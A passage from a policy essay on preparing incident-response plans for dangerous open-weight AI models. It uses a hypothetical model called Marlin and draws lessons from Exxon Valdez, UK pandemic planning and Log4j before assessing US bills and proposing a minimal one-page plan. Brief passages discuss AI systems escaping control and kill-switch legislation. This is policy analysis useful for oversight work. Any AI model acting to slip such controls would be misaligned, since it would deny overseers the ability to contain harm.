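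The sociologist Lee Clarke is more pessimistic about planning. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Clarke argues that organisations write some plans, which he calls "fantasy documents", mainly to reassure people that the organisations can control a danger. They tend to write them when nobody has enough experience to know what would work. The planners then compare the unfamiliar danger to a familiar one and borrow its solutions. American civil defence officials, for instance, planned for nuclear war as if it were a very large natural disaster.

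The Exxon Valdez is one of Clarke's main cases. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The oil companies had a plan for a spill of roughly this size, in which they promised to get equipment to a stricken ship within about five hours. The first equipment took more than twelve. Clarke argues that the plan would have failed even if the equipment had arrived faster, because the companies knew how to clean up small spills and had assumed, without evidence, that they could do the same with an enormous one.

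If a plan that covers open-weight models relies mainly on rolling the model back or restricting its users, somebody probably copied that action from a plan for hosted models, where it works. A short plan written on the assumption that existing copies will keep working is more useful, even if it is less reassuring.

Britain's preparations for a pandemic failed in a less extreme way. In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's 2011 strategy concentrated on influenza. The government assumed a new virus would inevitably spread widely, so it planned far more for coping with the illness and deaths than for preventing them. When a coronavirus arrived, ministers largely abandoned the strategy and had to improvise measures such as lockdowns and mass contact tracing.

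The planners had given coronaviruses some attention. A 2016 exercise called Alice considered an outbreak of MERS, a dangerous coronavirus, and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. A much larger exercise that year, Cygnus, dealt with influenza and produced 22 lessons. The National Audit Office reported in 2021 that the government had fully implemented only eight of the 22 by June 2020, so some of the failure lay in not acting on what the exercises had taught.

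Britain was still right to plan rather than rely on improvisation. The inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published findings and an action plan after each one. It also called for strategies that could adapt to different diseases. Similarly, a plan for open-weight models probably shouldn't be built entirely around hacking just because the past year's alarming models were good at it. Including DNA suppliers in a contact list would take very little effort.

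### Log4j and a danger already on thousands of machines

Log4j, free software that records what a program is doing, is in some ways a closer match to published weights than a pandemic, which ends or settles into something familiar. Programmers had built Log4j into so many products that many organisations did not know they were running it. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported a severe flaw to the volunteers who maintain it. The flaw became public on December 9, and attackers were soon using it worldwide.

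The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and industry experts, published its review of the response to the Log4j vulnerability in July 2022. The organisations that coped best knew where they used Log4j and had established ways to assess the risk and install updates. Few organisations had all this in place, so many had to start by searching their own systems for the software. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, more than 16 years of work for one full-time employee.

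The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the Log4j flaw. Attackers seemed to have used it less than many experts had feared, though the board found no authoritative source of data on this. It expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer. Much of the response was improvised cooperation between companies and officials who already had ways of talking to each other.

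Log4j shows that a response can do real good even when nobody can recall the copies. But people who run Log4j are potential victims and want the fix, whereas someone who keeps Marlin to plan an attack will ignore any update. The comparison works much better for the targets of an attack. If Marlin finds flaws in common software, hospitals and power companies are in the same position as Log4j's users, and they need to know what software they run and how to update it quickly. People exposed to a new pathogen have no equivalent update.

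### Whether rehearsal improves performance

There is limited evidence that exercises help, though most organisations assume they do. *What Is the Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (Elena Skryabina and colleagues, 2017), a review of research on exercises for health emergencies, found that participants generally gained confidence and knowledge of procedures, and that exercises revealed gaps in plans. But much of this comes from self-reports, often made soon after the exercise, which are weak evidence that participants would perform better in a real emergency.

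The bombing of Manchester Arena in May 2017 shows how an exercise can identify a problem without solving it. A large exercise a year earlier had revealed that the police officer in charge of the first response could become overloaded and hard for other services to reach. The public inquiry found that the same thing happened on the night of the attack, when fire crews took more than two hours to arrive.

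Alexander Arriaga and colleagues tested checklists for surgical emergencies in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013). They put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies, such as a cardiac arrest. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its emergencies and worked from memory in the rest. The teams missed 6% of the critical steps with the checklists and 23% without them.

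The surgical teams were skilled and in their own workplace, and they still forgot things under pressure. A developer's security team on day 90 would have far less practice at its task, so a checklist might help it even more. But doctors already know the right steps for a cardiac arrest. Nobody knows the right steps for a dangerous open-weight model that well, and a checklist doesn't help if its steps don't work. The surgical result therefore supports written steps for the parts of a response that people understand, such as whom to call and how to suspend downloads.

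### What to settle before a danger nobody can contain

Disaster researchers have long treated preparation and improvisation as partners. The sociologist Gary Kreps argued in 1991 that responders without preparation lose clarity and efficiency, while responders who can't improvise lose flexibility. New York and the surgical trial both fit this view. For a model like Marlin, the division might look like this:

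| Part of the response | Settle beforehand | Work out on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may suspend downloads or send a warning, and who stands in at night | Whether this result justifies it |
| Contacts | Named people at hubs, cloud hosts, institutes and likely targets | Who else this particular danger affects |
| Trigger | Which results require a meeting within a day | How severe the danger is |
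| Actions | How to suspend and restore files, and how to send a confidential warning | What defenders should look for or change |
| Practice | Calling everyone on the list and fixing what fails | How to replace whatever has broken |

The contact list is harder to draw up for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models have more complex supply chains than closed ones, which makes effective points of intervention difficult to find. This is a good reason to look for those points in advance.

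The comparison with other disasters is weaker for containment. Firefighters who arrive sooner can stop a fire while it is small, and most emergency planning assumes something similar is possible. Gruetzemacher (2026) deals with systems that have escaped control, including cases where regaining control is impossible, and proposes work on resilience alongside containment. People are running Marlin, so it hasn't escaped in that sense, but its developer can't regain control of the copies either. Planning therefore has to help mainly by getting likely targets to protect themselves sooner.

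Suppose Marlin helps people order dangerous DNA, and suppliers need 30 days to change how they screen orders. If an improvising developer warns them on day 111, the screening gap lasts for 51 days after the discovery. A developer with a playbook warns them on day 91, which shortens the gap to 31 days. If the suppliers have also practised making emergency changes and can finish in 5 days, the gap lasts only 6. In this example, preparing the suppliers saves 25 days and preparing the developer saves 20, so an exercise that includes only officials and AI companies would miss the larger saving.

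The work would also go on much longer than most responders are used to. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. Copies of Marlin will still work in a year. By then, the people who handled the discovery will have changed jobs, and new suppliers that never received the warning will have opened. Tabletop exercises usually last a few hours and end with a decision. A more useful exercise for open-weight models might start on day 200 and have a new team use their predecessors' files to work out whom they still need to warn.

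## Proposals to require a response plan before open release

A team that takes over a dangerous model on day 200 can use its predecessors' work only if they wrote it down. Z.ai says it has an emergency plan, though no law requires one, but few developers of open-weight models have published anything similar. Several organisations and members of Congress have proposed rules for the period before release. Most would require something close to a response plan, such as a test result, a framework document or a report to the government, but much of this might be of little use to a developer on day 90.

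### Voluntary guidance and an early-warning scheme

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups, published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in October 2023. Developers select their type of model and how they plan to release it, and get a matching list of recommended practices. For the most advanced models, the guidance favours starting with restricted access and a staged release, which amounts to a release gate. A 2024 follow-up paper on open models divided responsibilities among developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and application makers. Its measures for responding to misuse include reporting incidents and deciding in advance when to stop supporting or hosting a model. A developer that followed both documents would have parts of a response plan, but there is no penalty for ignoring them.

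The US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, also addressed response planning in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), publishing drafts in July 2024 and January 2025. Its objectives include planning how to manage misuse, managing the risk before release, and collecting and responding to information about misuse afterwards. It warns developers that they will have few ways to reverse a release once the weights are widely available. This guidance is voluntary too, and it leaves each developer to judge what response is adequate.

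*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much larger role for the government. Under its early-warning scheme, anyone who finds a dangerous ability in a model, whether a developer or an outside tester, reports it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator passes the report to officials who specialise in that kind of danger, and they work with the people who would have to defend against it.

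This scheme probably suits Marlin better than any of the other proposals, because it requires neither an attack nor the developer's cooperation. On day 90, the university group would write to the coordinator instead of a company's support address. The group could report a Chinese model in the same way, since outsiders can test published weights. But the scheme mainly informs defenders, and Marlin's developer could still reach day 90 without having decided anything.

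Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, focus on whether to publish the weights at all. They propose tiers in which a developer gives wider access only as it demonstrates more safety. Most models could stay fully open, and developers would not necessarily have to withdraw existing ones. A developer might offer a riskier model with clear scientific value only to vetted researchers, much as the UK Biobank does with medical data, or let people use it in a sandbox without holding the weights. If none of these arrangements is safe enough, the developer should not release the model.

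They also want developers to have a "staged-release playbook", which covers who gets access to a model rather than how to respond to harm. Their advice on emergencies is for governments. They say security and biosecurity agencies should set up teams to monitor and respond to AI incidents, hold joint drills with other countries, and consider adding biosecurity exercises to their national cyber drills. It is reasonable for developers to make careful release decisions and for governments to prepare for mistakes, but this leaves developers, who know their models best, with no written role once things go wrong.

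### The bills in Congress and the House report

Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI before it by early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The current Congress ends in early January, and the sponsors of any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

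The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closest to requiring a response plan. Under its July version, a large developer would have to write, follow and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) lists incident response among the framework's required contents. The regulator would have 180 days to set minimum requirements, and developers would have at least a year from enactment to publish their frameworks.

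The July bill covers open weights. Its definition of deployment includes giving a third party a model to use, modify or copy, and it lists the release of weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment. A covered company that started with hosted access, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, might have to assess the risk again before publishing the weights, depending on criteria the regulator would write.

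Like California's law, though, the bill does not count a worrying test result as a critical safety incident. A developer could therefore publish a framework that met this part of the bill but did not trigger a response to a finding like the university group's.

The bill partly avoids a weakness in DeepSeek's release tiers, under which a model can look less dangerous once a rival has published a stronger one. It excludes from catastrophic risk any information that people can already get from "a source other than a foundation model", so a rival's chatbot doesn't count. Another clause makes this less clear, because it covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from any downloadable model is public.

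Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Rep. Jay Obernolte, who led the July version, is not formally a sponsor of the new one. Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards.

Sen. Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

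The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or let their own staff use them. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

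That emergency power would start almost immediately, but it is the measure least suited to published weights. Most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, that lag will pass two to four times before the government's testing begins.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which could give them a financial reason to plan. But someone who uses Marlin to prepare an attack intends the result, so the rule may not cover the danger the university group found. It is also unclear how the SAFE and MONITOR proposals would treat derivatives, hubs and foreign developers.

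Legislators can easily write a rule with only hosted models in mind. In July, Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026). Applying this duty to every copy of a model would amount to a ban on publishing the weights of these systems, while applying it only to the developer's own service would do nothing about published weights. Congress should choose openly between these outcomes.

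An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, covers open release more clearly, because its definition of "deploy", as reproduced on congress.wiki, expressly includes releasing an open-source system. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to comply with an Energy Department evaluation programme before deploying them. Legisletter's *S. 2938* puts the penalty at $1 million a day.

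The November 2026 House report on Chinese open-weight models is mostly about the American companies that use them. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that the models are already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Their recommendations include building an American alternative, identifying which models are running, and sharing threat information. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the committees would also bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

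The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and years later Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models are harder to trace than equipment because people rename them and build them into other products. Replacing one can take months.

For responders, an inventory of the models an organization runs is probably the most useful of these ideas. A hospital that knows it runs a derivative of Marlin can act on a warning about Marlin the same day. But the inventory wouldn't include a model run by an attacker. In late September and early October, somebody broke into several large South Korean financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source attack tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

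| Proposal | Main measures | Covers open weights? | Reaches foreign developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, 2023–24 | Voluntary release gate, parts of a plan, incident reporting | Yes | Only if they choose to follow it |
| NIST AI 800-1, draft | Voluntary plan, release gate, response to reports of misuse | Yes | Only if they choose to follow it |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2024 | Reporting and a government coordinator | Yes | Yes, through outside testers |
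| Özcan and colleagues, 2025 | Release gate, plus response teams in government agencies | Yes | Only through shared standards |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Published framework with incident response, audits, reporting | Yes | On paper, if they are large enough |
| MONITOR Act | Release gate, through licensing | Unclear | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Release gate, framework, reporting, emergency orders | Unclear | Unclear |
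| House report, November 2026 | Tracking of models in use, sharing of threat information | Yes, Chinese ones | Through their American users |

### The case for a requirement

People who want mandatory rules generally don't trust companies to regulate themselves. Rep. Celeste Maloy, the SAFE draft's Republican backer, said companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other organisations told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow, and asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. ARI also wants a fair and clearly defined procedure for prohibiting, restricting or pausing deployment in the most serious cases. These arguments are for safety rules in general, but they apply almost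 unchanged to response plans.

A plan would let a company decide faster, because its staff would already know on day 90 who may suspend downloads. By then, the time saved would mainly be useful for warning defenders.

Naming someone also gives that person a reason to prepare. If the head of security knows they must decide whether to suspend downloads, they will probably find out how to suspend them, who covers weekends and whether the hub has an emergency number. Otherwise, a company may discover during an emergency that three executives each thought one of the others was in charge. Investigators can also compare what the named person did with what the plan required, which is hard when nobody had the job.

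The argument that applies especially to open weights is that writing a plan forces a developer to admit how little it could do after release. The author of a plan for Marlin has to go through the possible actions and acknowledge that almost none will affect copies already downloaded, whereas for a hosted model the author can write "shut it down" and add little else. If the people approving the release have to read the plan first, they may choose to start with hosted access or wait for another test, so the plan could help even if nobody ever has to use it.

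### Whether a release gate would do more

Critics can use the same argument against requiring a plan. If writing one mainly teaches a developer that it can't undo the release, perhaps lawmakers should regulate the release instead. An example with invented numbers helps show how far this is right.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model causes $10 million of harm a month. Somebody discovers the danger after three months. If the model is hosted, the developer shuts it down, so the harm totals $30 million. If the weights are public, people keep misusing the model until it becomes obsolete after 24 months, and the harm totals $240 million. Suppose also that a good response plan prevents a quarter of the harm that occurs after the discovery.

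| Choice | Harm if the model is dangerous | Expected harm, at a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | $30 million | $0.6 million |
| Open weights with a plan | $187.5 million | $3.75 million |
| Open weights without a plan | $240 million | $4.8 million |

Keeping the model hosted prevents $4.2 million of expected harm, while the response plan prevents about $1 million, so the critics are right that withholding the weights prevents more harm. But withholding them also takes away the benefits of open weights, and there is a 98% chance that the model is harmless. If those benefits are worth more than $4.2 million, the developer should release the weights, and a response plan is then worth having if it costs less than about $1 million.

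The figure of a quarter is the most doubtful number here, since nobody has measured how much harm a response to a dangerous open-weight model prevents. Monthly averages also describe fraud much better than a single attack that kills thousands of people. Even a small chance of such an attack could justify keeping the weights private.

Gates also let some dangerous models through. Suppose ten models a year would give serious uplift if their developers published them. Seven come from companies that have to pass a gate, and testers catch 80% of those seven. The testers miss 1.4 models and the other 3 never face a gate, so about 4.4 dangerous models still reach the public each year.

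Özcan and colleagues give an example of how developers' checks before release can differ. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That July, DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure help with weapons, so R1 may not have been as dangerous. But one company's caution does little to reduce the risk if another publishes a similar model. A response plan is meant for harmful models that are released despite such checks, including those whose developers tested them carefully.

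### Defences that work against any model

Another objection is that money spent on plans for individual models would do more good elsewhere. Screening DNA orders, updating software faster and watching for unusual diseases would help against Marlin, its successor and attackers who use no AI. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for stricter DNA screening and stronger cybersecurity for infrastructure such as power grids and nuclear plants.

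This objection is largely right about priorities. A government that could afford only one of better DNA screening and a collection of company response plans should choose the screening. But a plan costs far less, and general defences often work better when the people running them know what to look for. A laboratory can't test for everything, so a private warning about the kind of agent Marlin helps with could help it decide what to test for first. Özcan and colleagues similarly want agencies in these fields to exchange information with AI safety institutes, so that each learns early about dangers in the other's field.

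Developers could also avoid much of the cost by writing one standing plan for the whole company instead of a new plan for every model. Each release would add a page listing where the files are, which companies host the model and what findings would lead the developer to reconsider its decision to publish.

### Small developers and foreign ones

Small companies complain, reasonably, that they can't afford the compliance staff of a large laboratory. The July FRONTIER Act addresses this by exempting them. A company would have to publish a framework only if, over three years, it and its affiliates had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would face assessments by licensed outside organisations. Rep. Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said the bill focused on "the handful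 of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

If Marlin's developer had spent $300 million, it would also be exempt. The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so it couldn't extend the bill to smaller companies if cheaper training let them build more dangerous models. But the costly parts of the bill are the audits and assessments. A few people could write a basic response plan in a week or two, and Congress could require one from much smaller companies without requiring the rest.

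The July bill applies to any sufficiently large developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce, which seems broad enough to include a Chinese company whose model Americans download. But it would be difficult to enforce against a company with no American staff or property. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3 despite already being on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to it.

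Model hubs might have more success. Hugging Face could require an emergency contact and a one-page plan from anyone who uploads a very capable model, wherever the developer is based. A company that wants American users would have a good reason to comply, and supplying a contact takes almost no effort. Some uploaders would go to another site or give false details. Hugging Face would also have to define "very capable", and it would struggle to apply that definition to thousands of derivatives.

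### Defenders who rely on open models

Supporters of open models point out that defenders use them too. Hugging Face's investigators used GLM-5.2 in July after hosted models refused to help. Özcan and colleagues add that open weights give startups, teachers and governments tools they might not otherwise have, and let independent researchers test a model directly. A rule that discouraged open release could therefore leave defenders worse off while attackers kept using the models they already had.

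This is a good argument against a ban, but a plan doesn't stop anyone from publishing. The argument does mean that the plan should let known security teams keep their access and should specify when the company will restore the files if the alarm turns out to be false.

A requirement could still become a ban on open release if a regulator kept rejecting plans because they could not stop the weights from spreading. To prevent this, Congress would need to list what an adequate plan must include and leave containment off the list.

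Companies that favour openness have their own reason to accept a modest requirement. Özcan and colleagues fear that a single major misuse could turn the public against open models. In the week after an attack, a developer that had promptly warned the likely targets would be much better placed to answer calls for a ban than one still looking for their contact details.

### Plans that only satisfy a regulator

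A legal requirement could also produce a lot of what Clarke called fantasy documents. Companies might copy one another's wording, send it to the regulator and never read it again. The July FRONTIER Act's main protection against this is a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer follows its own framework, but a company can pass by following a bad plan. Only the very largest developers would also have a licensed outside organisation judge whether their measures were adequate.

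A regulator might learn more by testing a response plan than by reading it. It could call a developer's emergency contact on a Sunday evening, ask for a harmless test file to be removed from a hub, and record how long the removal takes. A company with an impressive written plan but nobody on duty would fail within the hour. The call would test only the simplest part of a response, but every developer should be able to get that part right.

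False confidence in a response plan does the most damage before release, because people who think they have a remedy may publish a model they would otherwise have held back. The best protection is probably to require the plan to list the actions that will have no effect on downloaded copies, and to require whoever approves the release to sign that page.

### A minimal plan for Marlin

Marlin's developer could write a basic one-page plan before day 0. This version assumes the developer has a download list from gated access on Hugging Face and two cloud companies will also serve Marlin to their customers. It follows the five parts of a playbook and adds one line on what the plan can't do.

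| Part | Line in the plan | Can the developer do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hold a meeting within 24 hours of a credible finding that Marlin gives serious uplift, or of evidence that somebody has used it for serious harm | Yes |
| Trigger | Have an AI safety institute repeat the test within seven days | **No:** an institute has to agree |
| Decision-maker | The head of security may suspend downloads without asking anyone, and the head of research stands in | Yes |
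| Actions | Take down the official files and the company's own hosted service within two hours | Yes |
| Actions | Email everyone on the download list with a warning and a safer alternative | Yes |
| Actions | Suspend derivatives and copies that other people have uploaded | **No:** the hub decides |
| Actions | Stop cloud companies from serving Marlin, except to known security teams | **No:** the cloud companies decide |
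| Actions | Get likely targets to strengthen their defences after a private warning | **No:** the targets have to act |
| Actions | Restore the official files after 14 days unless a second test confirms the danger | Yes |
| Contacts | Keep night-time numbers for the hub, both cloud companies, CAISI, UK AISI and the main DNA suppliers | **No:** each has to provide one and answer it |
| Rehearsal | Twice a year, call every number and take down and restore a test file | **No:** the other organisations have to take part |
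| Limits | Before release, the chief executive signs a statement that none of these steps will disable existing copies | Yes |

The developer can carry out six of the twelve lines alone. On day 90, those six would mostly limit new downloads and inform people who are willing to listen. The lines more likely to reduce harm at that point, such as getting suppliers to screen orders differently, depend on organisations that have not promised to help.

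Before release, the developer can find out which outside organizations would help respond to a harmful model. It could ask CAISI whether anyone there would repeat a test within a week, and ask cloud companies whether their contracts let them stop serving a model in an emergency. If a cloud company says it must give customers 30 days' notice, the developer should write 30 days in the plan. If nobody answers, the people approving the release should know that too.

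A law that applied only to developers would secure, at best, the six lines marked "Yes". For the rest, Congress would also have to require hubs and cloud companies to keep an emergency contact on duty, and make one government office responsible for arranging tests and passing on warnings. The coordinator that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024 could do that job. Marlin's developer, or the university group, could then reach the testers, the relevant agencies and the DNA suppliers with one call.
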